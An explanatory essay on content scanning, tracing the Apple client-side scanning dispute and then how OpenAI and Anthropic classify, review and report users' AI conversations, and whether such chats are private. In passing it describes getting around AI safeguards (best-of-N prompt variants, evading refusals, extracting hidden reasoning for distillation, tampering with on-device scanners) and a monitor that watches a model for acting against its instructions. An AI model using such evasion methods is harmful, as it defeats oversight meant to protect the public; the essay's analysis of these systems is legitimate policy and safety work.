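# Risks of scanning private AI conversations, and what the client-side scanning debate shows about them

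## What client-side scanning is and why cryptographers opposed it

Content scanning is the automatic checking of what people write, send or store against a list or description of unwanted material. Spam filters scan email. Social networks and cloud storage companies scan uploads for nudity, terrorist propaganda or images of child abuse, and companies that run AI assistants now scan users' conversations. Human reviewers read some of the flagged material, and the companies report a few users to the police.

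Few people would object to most of the aims of scanning, but a scanner has to search everyone's material, much of it private, to find the little that matters. Cryptographers and security researchers worked out what can go wrong during an earlier dispute over client-side scanning. This kind of scanning checks content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption, and reports matches to someone else. The dispute peaked in 2021, when Apple announced that it would check iPhone photos for images of child abuse.

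### Encryption, fingerprints and classifiers

End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it. The sender's phone scrambles each message, the recipient's phone holds the key that unscrambles it, and the company passes along data it cannot read. Ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way to the company, which can read it on arrival. A company that adopts end-to-end encryption can therefore no longer scan messages on its own servers.

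For decades, governments have disliked being unable to read encrypted messages. They first tried to restrict encryption, then to require a spare key for the authorities, and most democracies had dropped both ideas by the end of the twentieth century. Client-side scanning leaves the encryption in place and reads the message on the user's device, where it is not encrypted.

There are two ways to recognise unwanted material. The first, perceptual hashing, looks for copies of known files. A perceptual hash function turns a picture into a short string of digits, called a fingerprint, and gives pictures that look alike the same or nearly the same fingerprint. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format therefore does not hide it. The company compares fingerprints and never needs to hold the original images, which matters when possessing them is a crime. The method can be very accurate. Private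 tests of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, found a false match rate of around one in 50 billion, according to *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), but that figure assumes nobody is trying to fool the system. The method also cannot detect new pictures, because they are not on the list of known files.

To detect new material, a company needs a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category such as "threat of violence" or "harmless". Developers train it on examples of both, and it then estimates how closely new content resembles each. Classifiers are usually the best tool for text, since no list could hold every threatening sentence. They also leave more room for error than a list does, because resemblance is a matter of degree. A flag is a report from either kind of scanner that something may be what it was built to find. A flag on innocent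 content is a false positive, and a failure to flag content the scanner was built to find is a false negative.

### From the server to the phone

The standard account of how these systems run comes from Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by fourteen computer scientists, among them Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. With server-side scanning, where the checking happens on the provider's computers, the steps are these:

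1. The provider chooses a perceptual hash function and gives it to a curator, the organisation that holds the target material. For child abuse images the curator is a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.
2. The curator runs the function over its collection and returns a list of fingerprints.
3. Users send content to the server or through it.
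4. The server fingerprints each item and compares it with the list. Suspect items can go to a human reviewer.
5. Depending on the material and the local law, the provider may report confirmed matches to the authorities.
6. The curator updates the list from time to time. Where the other side adapts quickly, as spammers do, that can mean every day.

If the provider uses a classifier, the curator trains a model on its material instead of compiling a list, and the server runs the model on whatever users send.

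This sequence changes little when the scanner moves to the device. The provider builds the list into its software and ships it to every phone in a routine update, and the phone does the comparison. A match will probably trigger another automatic check on a server, and perhaps a human review, before anyone calls the police. In some versions the phone only warns its user or notifies a child's parents.

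The consequences change much more. A scanner on a server checks what people have chosen to upload or send, under terms they accepted when they signed up. A scanner on a phone can also check things that would never have left it, such as a note someone wrote for their own use, and Abelson and colleagues thought this erased the line between what a person shares and what they keep private. The provider also gives up some advantages. On its own servers it can keep the list and the algorithm secret, use as much computing power as it likes, and compare millions of accounts at once, which is how spam filters improve. On a phone, the person the scanner may report can take it apart at leisure, and so can a criminal or a foreign intelligence service that buys the same model.

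Phones already carry software that inspects everything on them, such as antivirus programs. The fourteen researchers argued that client-side scanning differs because it works against the phone's owner on someone else's behalf, while antivirus software protects the owner.

### Apple's proposal

Apple was the first company to put forward a concrete design, in August 2021. It would have covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so people who did not use that service would not have been affected. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* made clear that the design did not cover the Messages app either. Apple confused the public debate by announcing two other features on the same day. One was a change to its voice assistant, and the other was a classifier that would warn children about nude pictures in Messages and could tell the parents of children under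 13. The Messages feature sent nothing to Apple or the police.

The photo scanner used a perceptual hash that Apple called NeuralHash. According to Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), the phone would fingerprint each photo before upload and compare it with an encrypted list of known abuse images, without being able to read the result. It would then attach a "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Below that threshold, dummy vouchers also kept the servers from counting the matches.

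Apple planned more checks once an account reached the threshold. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, reviewing the design on his blog Educated Guesswork, quoted Apple's plan to run a different perceptual hash on its servers to throw out innocent pictures that someone had doctored to match. An Apple employee would then look at the low-resolution copies, and Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC only if the copies showed abuse.

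The thirty-match threshold provided most of the protection against accidental flags. In Apple's test, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs, but Apple planned for a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 20,000 innocent photos has about a 2% chance of containing at least one false match. Across a billion devices with libraries that size, about 20 million would have one. The expected number of false matches in each library is λ = 20,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.02, so if the errors are independent, the chance of thirty or more is roughly λ³⁰/30!, which is below 10⁻⁸⁰. A library would have to hold more than five million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion, the limit Apple had set.

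The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that false matches are independent. Someone who keeps forty near-identical photos of one scene could get forty false matches from a single coincidence. The calculation also leaves out false matches that people create on purpose, as researchers soon did with NeuralHash.

Two more safeguards applied to the list. An image could be added only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had each supplied it, so that no single government could add one on its own. Every iPhone in the world would also carry the same list, with a published fingerprint that users and auditors could check.

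None of this calmed people much. By 10 August, an open letter against the plan had over 7,000 signatures, according to MacRumors (2021). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, later delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures to Apple's executives. On 3 September, Apple said it would take more time "over the coming months" to collect views and make improvements, Fortune (2021) reported. Thorn (2021), a group that works against child sexual abuse, said the same day that it was disappointed and asked for a timeline.

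### Four objections

*Bugs in our Pockets* followed on 15 October. It credited Apple for publishing its design and for putting some of the best people in the field on it, but still rejected the result. Most of its many objections, to client-side scanning in general and to Apple's version, fall under four headings.

One risk is false positives. Every scanner flags some innocent content, and with billions of messages a day, even a small error rate affects a great many people. Another is evasion, because people with the most to hide will alter their material, disable the scanner or change apps, so that only everyone else is scanned. A third is function creep, the use of a system beyond its original purpose. Once a scanner is on every device, only policy limits it to its original target, and a secret list of targets makes changes hard to notice. The last is exposure, since the scanner and the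 data it collects give dishonest insiders, hackers, hostile governments and abusive partners a new way into people's private lives.

The researchers found no design that would help the police substantially without undue risk to law-abiding people. The peer-reviewed version, *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. Apple's one failed attempt could not establish so general a claim, but the claim is persuasive because so many of Apple's protections were settings that Apple controlled. Cryptography enforced the threshold, but Apple chose the number thirty and could have chosen three. The two-country rule depended on Apple being willing and able to apply it.

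### The case for scanning

The most careful reply came in July 2022 from Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Both had long experience of the police side of the problem, and they wrote for themselves, not for the government.

Levy and Robinson began with what would be lost under end-to-end encryption. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million reports in 2021, but Levy and Robinson thought this number close to useless on its own, because many of the reports seem to come from people sharing a picture in disgust or as a bad joke. Their British figures are more informative. That year the National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports and passed 20,038 on to local forces and its own teams. Industry reports led British police to arrest or formally interview more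 than 6,500 people, and the authorities to protect more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson admitted that they could not trace individual convictions to individual reports. Still, most of those reports depended on companies being able to see content, which end-to-end encryption prevents.

They also complained that the whole debate had been about one offence, offenders swapping known images. They listed seven patterns of harm, including teenagers sending each other nude pictures, adults grooming children, and abuse being live-streamed to paying viewers. Nearly every objection depends on which pattern is at issue.

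Levy and Robinson conceded that an offender could easily evade scanning by modifying the app so that the scanner saw a harmless picture while the real one went out encrypted. This wouldn't work if a server did the scanning, because the server checks the same picture it delivers. But in a grooming case the scanner can run on the child's phone, and the child has no reason to tamper with it. Levy and Robinson proposed a language model that runs entirely on the phone, recognises the signs of grooming, warns the child and suggests reporting the conversation. This is the most persuasive idea in their paper, and it avoids much of the criticism because the user decides whether anyone else sees the messages. However, they also thought it might be right for the phone to report without asking if a child was in imminent danger or a reliable hash had matched.

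They argued that human review limits the harm from false positives. A moderator at the company normally looks at a flagged image, then NCMEC does, then the national police, so a doctored picture of a cat should not get anyone arrested. This is a good answer to the fear of wrongful arrest, although they acknowledged that a few companies skip the moderator. It is a weaker answer on privacy, because a stranger has to look at an innocent picture to clear it.

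Levy and Robinson thought function creep "relatively simple to fix". The child-protection bodies would agree on one list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered a single entry. The scanner would not run with any other version, and independent auditors would confirm that the list held only abuse images. The law currently hinders such audits, but Levy and Robinson expected that to be easy to overcome.

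This would catch a secret addition to the list, but it would not stop a government from openly passing a law that requires a longer one, which is a large part of what the cryptographers feared. It also works only if the scanner uses a list. A scanner that looks for new text or new images has to use some kind of classifier, and auditors can test a classifier on examples but cannot inspect its contents to certify that it responds to only one kind of material.

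They did not think scanning code created any special exposure, because the same teams would write and patch it as the rest of the app, and operating systems and antivirus programs already have deeper access to a phone than a messaging app would. They also rejected the claim that scanning works against the user. They argued that it spares people pictures they never asked to see, and that antivirus and anti-fraud software also sometimes incriminates the owner of the device. The two sides do seem to disagree about whether a person's own phone should be allowed to report them for the good of others, which engineering cannot settle.

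Levy and Robinson concluded that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations, but acknowledged that they had not done a full security analysis of any system. They were much more skeptical that AI could replace access to content by judging people from metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when. Under that approach, police would get tips amounting to "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", with no evidence attached, and could rarely act on them.

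### Withdrawal

Apple abandoned the plan on 7 December 2022. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022), it said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data". Around the same time, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for photos, backups and notes in iCloud. Apple had been able to read those photos on its servers, but it could no longer do so for users who turned the encryption on.

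Apple explained its decision more fully the following August, after a campaign group called the Heat Initiative told the company it would soon publicly demand the scheme's revival. In a letter to the group, Apple (2023) wrote that it had looked at scanning "from virtually every angle" and found no practical way to do it without endangering its users. It said that scanning everyone's stored files would give data thieves new openings and create pressure to search for other kinds of content, and that users could not be sure the tool was not being used to search for political or religious material. It added that systems elsewhere had already caught innocent parents who had shared pictures of their babies.

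Apple made three of the critics' four objections in that letter, after spending 2021 answering them. It did not name a flaw in the threshold, the two-country rule or the audits it had designed, but it had apparently stopped believing that such safeguards were enough.

Apple kept Communication Safety, which grew out of the Messages classifier and reports to nobody outside the family. It blurs nude images on the phone and is on by default for users under 18. Apple (2026) announced in June that it would also block gore and violence. People also sued Apple over known abuse images in iCloud. On 14 July 2026 a judge dismissed one such suit and said it was for lawmakers to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

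## How AI conversations are scanned now

Encryption led to proposals for scanning messages on people's phones, but it is rarely an obstacle for AI companies. They can scan conversations on their own servers because an assistant has to process a message in readable form to answer it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both described their scanning systems at some length, but they keep most of the exact thresholds private.

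### While the model answers

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Each classifier is a version of Claude that Anthropic has instructed or trained to spot one kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). They check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier chats and material from connected services, so a user can trigger one with text that someone else wrote.

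If the cybersecurity classifier fires, Fable does not answer. Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user. The conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, and it may switch again if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had a switch, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). The company had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

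If a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt, which guides the model's behaviour and is normally hidden from users. Anthropic promises to notify users when it switches models, but it didn't mention a notice when it described this kind of steering.

When a request touches on biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may run an extra check before the user sees any of the answer, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. If the answer passes, the user sees it. Otherwise, the user may get nothing. OpenAI says a notice about the check does not mean it has found a violation.

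A user's past behaviour can also affect the answers they get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called "safety context" that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users whom its systems have marked as potentially high-risk, so two people could type the same question and get different answers. Another system monitors Astra whenever it uses tools such as a web browser, looking for signs that it is acting against its instructions. This system is aimed at the model, but it has to follow the user's session as well.

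### Patterns across many requests

Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. In a "best-of-N" attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look like ordinary work until someone connects the separate requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives these examples to justify keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers who previously had a promise of zero retention.

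One way to find such patterns is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then the summaries are analysed together for signs that the account is being misused. One request for a political post is not suspicious, but a thousand requests for posts in the voices of different invented citizens suggest an influence operation. Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, compare accounts with outside reports of attacks, and watch hacker forums.

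In June 2026, OpenAI said that many risky requests in a short time could lead to extra checks on everything an account sent to certain models, including questions unrelated to biology or hacking. Activity in Codex, its coding agent, could affect ChatGPT on the same account. The checks were temporary, but new risky requests could extend them.

Anthropic may apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators and remove those filters after a period with few or no violations, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. A more sensitive filter produces more flags of every kind, including false ones, so someone the system has wrongly marked as a violator becomes more likely to be wrongly flagged again.

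### Human review and its outcomes

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who look at a flagged conversation in context, including the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review. OpenAI uses people because automated systems can detect signs of danger but miss what the user meant. It's less clear how many flags reach a person. The Italian edition of OpenAI's moderation policy, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, states only that the company's team "may review flagged content".

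Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers may be able to read it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic may keep flagged chats from consumer accounts for up to two years.

When scanning flags a chat, ChatGPT usually warns the user, blocks the answer or stops the user from sharing the chat. OpenAI bans people only for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

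OpenAI sometimes contacts someone else. If a teenager with a linked parental account shows signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents, but it does not give them the conversation. In April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. If reviewers find an imminent and credible threat to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

### What the scanners look for

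The two companies' lists overlap a good deal. The main categories are these:

| Category | What the scanners look for | Reason for scanning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | Known and new images, grooming, trafficking | Harm to children, and a legal duty to report | Report to NCMEC |
| Violence | Threats and plans for attacks | OpenAI warns that violent intent can quickly become action | Refusal or ban, sometimes a report to the police |
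| Self-harm | Signs that the user is in danger | The user's own safety | Crisis helplines, sometimes an alert to parents |
| Cyberattacks | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Anthropic fears large-scale attacks | Delay, block or weaker model |
| Biological weapons | Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design | Anthropic fears catastrophic damage | Delay, block or weaker model |
| Copying the model | Attempts to extract its hidden reasoning | No specific reason in Anthropic's help articles | Block |
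| Advanced AI development | Work on large training systems and AI chips | No specific reason in Anthropic's help articles | Weaker model |

Anthropic deliberately made its biology classifiers cover far more than weapons, and it advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1 for now. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes two programmes that give fuller access to those who prove who they are, one for life-science organisations and one for people who do defensive security work. A legitimate researcher can therefore avoid some of the scanner's mistakes, but only by giving up some anonymity.

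Scanning for attempts to copy a model has a more commercial purpose. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than doing the original research. Anthropic blocks prompts that ask Claude to repeat its internal reasoning word for word, though users can still ask why it did something. This may also help safety, since a copied model would not come with Anthropic's classifiers. But this scanner protects Anthropic's business in a way that a scanner for child abuse images does not, and both run on users' private conversations.

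### Consumer, business and developer accounts

The provider of a consumer account deals directly with the person typing, so it can warn or ban that person. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations before it introduced the 30-day rule, so the rule changed nothing for consumers.

On a business account, the employer's contract with the provider can set different terms. Businesses that use Claude's ordinary chat app through an enterprise plan also have standard retention. The new rule mainly affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, where the provider promises by contract to keep no prompts or responses after it has processed a request.

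Developers build models into their own products through an application programming interface (API). The provider may know who the developer is but not who is typing, so OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for each user that does not reveal a name or email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer's organisation gets an error and a warning email if its requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If the developer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI can block one user without affecting the others. It cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake.

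The cybersecurity rules are more lenient. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspensions are temporary, and OpenAI suspends an individual user only after a human review and warnings. If an organisation doesn't provide identifiers for its individual users, the whole organisation may lose access. A tutoring app with thousands of pupils could therefore stop working because one pupil tried to write malware.

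Anthropic leaves API developers to decide what happens after a block. A blocked request goes to a weaker model only if the developer has set that up.

OpenAI and Anthropic still scan conversations from customers with zero retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have their prompts and responses left out of these logs, but automated checks still run on each request as it comes in. For customers with zero retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look like cyberattacks, which it does not do by default for other API customers. Anthropic has allowed some organisations to use Fable with zero retention for a limited time, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

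The main loss is the ability to compare requests over time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that would look for patterns without showing staff the content.

### The duty to report child abuse material

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It scans the images and files that customers submit through the API for child sexual abuse material, and if a classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.

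The company attributes this exception to US law. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent child abuse material to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. In 2024, Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, according to Tech Policy Press. The text of the 2024 act on GovInfo also requires providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days. If a provider only has signs that someone is planning such a crime, it may report them but does not have to, according to PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*.

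The duty to report depends on what the provider knows, so a company that learns of an apparent abuse image has to report it even if it had intended to delete the file a second later. Zero retention is a contract with a customer, and a contract cannot release a company from federal law. In practice, the company also has to keep the image long enough for someone to check it.

However, Section 2258A does not require providers to monitor users or scan what they send for this material. A provider that never scanned would have little to report. OpenAI keeps and reports what it finds because the law requires it to, but it chose to scan, and it has to defend that choice on the ground that scanning protects children.

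### What the companies report

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include bans for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms or using Claude from countries it does not serve, so the increase does not mean there were eight times as many dangerous conversations. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many bans came from scanning what people wrote.

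Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about a tenth of the appeals but less than half a percent of all bans. Neither figure shows how often bans were mistaken, because most banned users did not appeal and some of them may have been innocent.

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 and divides them by type. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with fingerprints of known images, and 2,018, or about one in seven, came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. These three types don't account for the remaining 254 reports.

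OpenAI sent many more reports, 126,597 in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It had sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and only 947 in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes follow-up reports, so these figures don't show the number of offenders. The increase could reflect more users, more image uploads or better detection as much as more abuse. Part of the gap between the companies may come from their products, because Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*.

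OpenAI gives no figure for banned accounts on the same page, so the two companies' bans can't be compared. Both are still minor sources of reports to NCMEC. Twice OpenAI's half-year total would be less than 1% of the reports NCMEC received from all companies in 2021.

### The case for scanning

The companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but they do not think this is enough. People keep finding ways around refusals, so providers use a separate classifier to catch what the model lets through. A model also has access only to the current conversation and any memory the product gives it, so it cannot detect that one person has spent a week asking for pieces of the same attack from five accounts.

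The argument for scanning gets stronger as the models improve. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its label for a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An AI company's own product may write the malware, whereas a messaging company only carries what criminals write to each other. It is hard to argue that a company selling such a product should make no effort to find out whether people are using it to break into hospitals.

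There is also evidence of misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI found a Russian influence operation using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators, and that accounts linked to the Chinese government had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* adds a crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, and Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned for seeking help with phishing and malware.

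Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious use between March 2025 and March 2026, as summarised in AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026). The holders of 560 accounts had used AI to help write malware, and the holders of another 54 had used it to move between machines in networks they had already broken into.

These cases show that the scanners find real attackers, but they are weaker evidence that the scanners stop attacks, because the companies chose which cases to publish and a ban only cuts someone off from one provider. The hackers behind those 54 accounts had broken into a network before Anthropic banned them, and the Russian operation was already using several companies' models.

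Nearly all of these cases also involve organised groups whose behaviour forms a pattern over time. The cases therefore support scanning for hacking and propaganda much better than scanning for violence, where a company has to pick out one dangerous person from many others who are angry, frightened or writing fiction.

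## Is a conversation with an assistant a private space?

The cryptographers' objections concerned scanners on people's phones, while AI companies scan on their own servers. The objections may still apply, because Abelson and colleagues counted a system as a client if people intend it to be a private space, regardless of the underlying technology or whose computer does the work. On this test, a file server in someone's home and an encrypted messenger are both clients, while a blog is a server even if its author hosts it personally. Writing the year before ChatGPT appeared, they left cloud backups and online drives in a grey area.

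Applied to assistants, the test suggests a short argument:

1. Scanning a private space is a search.
2. People use assistants as private spaces.
3. So scanning conversations with assistants is a search.

A search, in the ordinary sense, is looking through someone's private things for something to act on. If scanning conversations is called a search, the company owes its users a justification. The label does not make scanning wrong, since police search houses with a warrant and airports search everyone's bags.

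### When scanning is a search

The first premise is too broad. Software has inspected private material for decades without people feeling searched. In his *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi defended a Google feature that listens to phone calls for signs of a scam and warns the user. The model runs on the phone and, according to Google, doesn't report to anyone. Kobeissi compared it to a spam filter, and argued that Apple's 2021 design was dangerous because it would have sent its findings to Apple and the police. Other experts feared that a harmless local scanner might start reporting later, which is a reason to watch the scanner but does not make the current version a search.

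So scanning a private space is a search only if the result goes to someone who may act on it against the owner. By this standard, a check that withholds one dangerous answer and leaves no record is closer to a spam filter, but a check that marks the account as risky or sends the conversation to a reviewer is a search.

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a transfer of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. They follow a conversation through five stages: the user writes to get an answer, a classifier processes the same words to find danger, a reviewer reads them to decide whether to report, the police receive them, and prosecutors may use them to punish. Each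 move to a new stage needs its own justification, so a good reason to warn the police is not automatically a good reason to prosecute.

They start from the view that companies should use conversations only to reply to users, unless they can justify another use. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards. Abelson and colleagues were stricter about phones, wanting scanning only after a court had authorised it.

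American law doesn't settle whether a conversation with an assistant is private, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restrains the government, not companies. But courts have had to decide the related question of whether people give up their privacy by handing information to a company. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that phone users keep an expectation of privacy in their location history even after opting in to Google's service. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

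Kagan's opinion also mentioned emails, documents, photographs and calendars on a company's servers, but the ACLU of Massachusetts cautioned that this was a comment and not yet law. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the question open for chatbots.

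### What people tell assistants

The best evidence for the second premise is *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and as a group the respondents ranked chatbot conversations as more sensitive than email and social media posts. About 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

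On average, the same people moderately doubted that their conversations would stay private. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, their average answer was about 0.4 standard deviations below neutral, so a sizeable minority probably did expect privacy. This estimate comes from the study's test statistic of −6.9 for 300 people (6.9/√300).

People therefore write to assistants as if the conversation were private, though they don't always believe it is. A conversation can be private even when the speaker suspects that others can hear, as when a patient whispers to a doctor on a crowded ward. The 2021 test also includes intention, but it doesn't specify whether the user's or the company's intention counts. The two often match, at least in companies' advertising. Christakis (2026), a European lawyer, argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that companies build their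 interfaces to invite confidences.

Many conversations with an assistant are not private spaces. A script that requests thousands of fake political posts involves nobody's private space, and few people would mind much if a reviewer saw them fix a spreadsheet formula. A company often can't tell which conversations are private without looking at them, but it can tell developer accounts from consumer accounts, and the claim that conversations are private is much stronger for consumers.

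One recent case depends on whether a chat with an assistant is private. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), a woman wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would attack the local sheriff's office. She later said that she used Claude like a "diary". Anthropic's systems flagged the entry, a reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, who arrested her. She faces a felony charge under a Florida law that covers written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. It is hard to see how the law applies if a chat is like a diary, but Anthropic's staff could read the entry, as the reviewer did.

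### How assistants differ from messengers

Anyone who wants to reject the comparison with client-side scanning has plenty of material:

| | Encrypted messenger | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Other side of the conversation | Another person | The provider's model |
| What the provider can normally read | Who wrote to whom, and when | The whole conversation |
| Where a scanner runs | The user's phone | The provider's servers |
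| What users agreed to | Messages that only the people in the conversation can read | Terms that allow scanning and review |
| Provider's part in a crime | Carries the messages | May write the malware |
| Main target of scanning | Copies of known images | Requests, plans and intentions |

The difference in the first row damages the argument most. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) defines a third party as anyone who is neither the sender nor the intended recipient of a message. By that definition, a company that carries Alice's message to Bob is a third party, but the company that runs a cloud assistant isn't one when she asks it about the weather. It has to process her words to answer, so it is reading them as a recipient reads a letter, not searching them.

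The reply is that a user who asks for a weather forecast gives the company her words for that purpose, and scanning them for threats does not help produce the forecast. She may also not think she is writing to a company. Knodel and Fábrega (2025) point out in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* that people often treat assistants as personal tools, although corporations own them and control access to the data.

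Judges have faced the same ambiguity. A New York judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude about his defence were not protected, because Claude is not a lawyer and his lawyers had not told him to consult it, TechSpot reported. On the same day, a Michigan judge let a woman representing herself withhold her ChatGPT conversations from her former employer, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Ruling Sparks Legal Warning*. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, published by the Stanford Law Review, cites a commentator who compares such a chat to a client's notepad.

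The objection still changes the complaint. The user chose to share the information, so the harm is closer to a breach of confidence than to a break-in. Such a breach can be serious, but the usual remedy is to limit what the confidant may do with the information, not to forbid them to hear it.

Without end-to-end encryption, OpenAI can run a classifier on its own servers, so another of the 2021 objections to client-side scanning, that it gives hackers something new to exploit on the phone, does not apply. But a conversation can be private without being encrypted, just as a letter in an envelope is. Abelson and colleagues also observed that server-side scanners mostly examined files that people shared by link, so companies were not typically looking at material private to one account. A conversation with an assistant usually is private to one account, which makes it a worse candidate for routine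 scanning than a shared photo.

Companies can answer that users accepted the terms. Knodel and colleagues review research showing that very few people read such terms, and that reading them for all of a person's apps would take hundreds of hours a year. American courts often treat continued use as agreement anyway. Even a diligent reader would learn little about reports to the police. Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 public documents from six large American AI companies, and no company disclosed which specific facts lead to a report or whether it would tell the user afterwards.

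Informed consent seems to matter to users. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 invented scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and collected 9,000 judgements. Informed consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how acceptable people found the sharing. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company had no detectable effect, and neither did the purpose, even though the purposes included fighting terrorism. A report to the police has to identify the user, so of the three factors that mattered, only consent could make it acceptable. However, the scenarios involved sharing with outsiders, and people may be more relaxed about a classifier inside the company.

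The provider's role in the harm is a much better defence, and it works well for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is less convincing for the Florida diary entry, because the threat did not depend on anything Claude could supply. It might still apply if assistants encourage violence, as Florida alleges in a lawsuit that says ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 university shooting.

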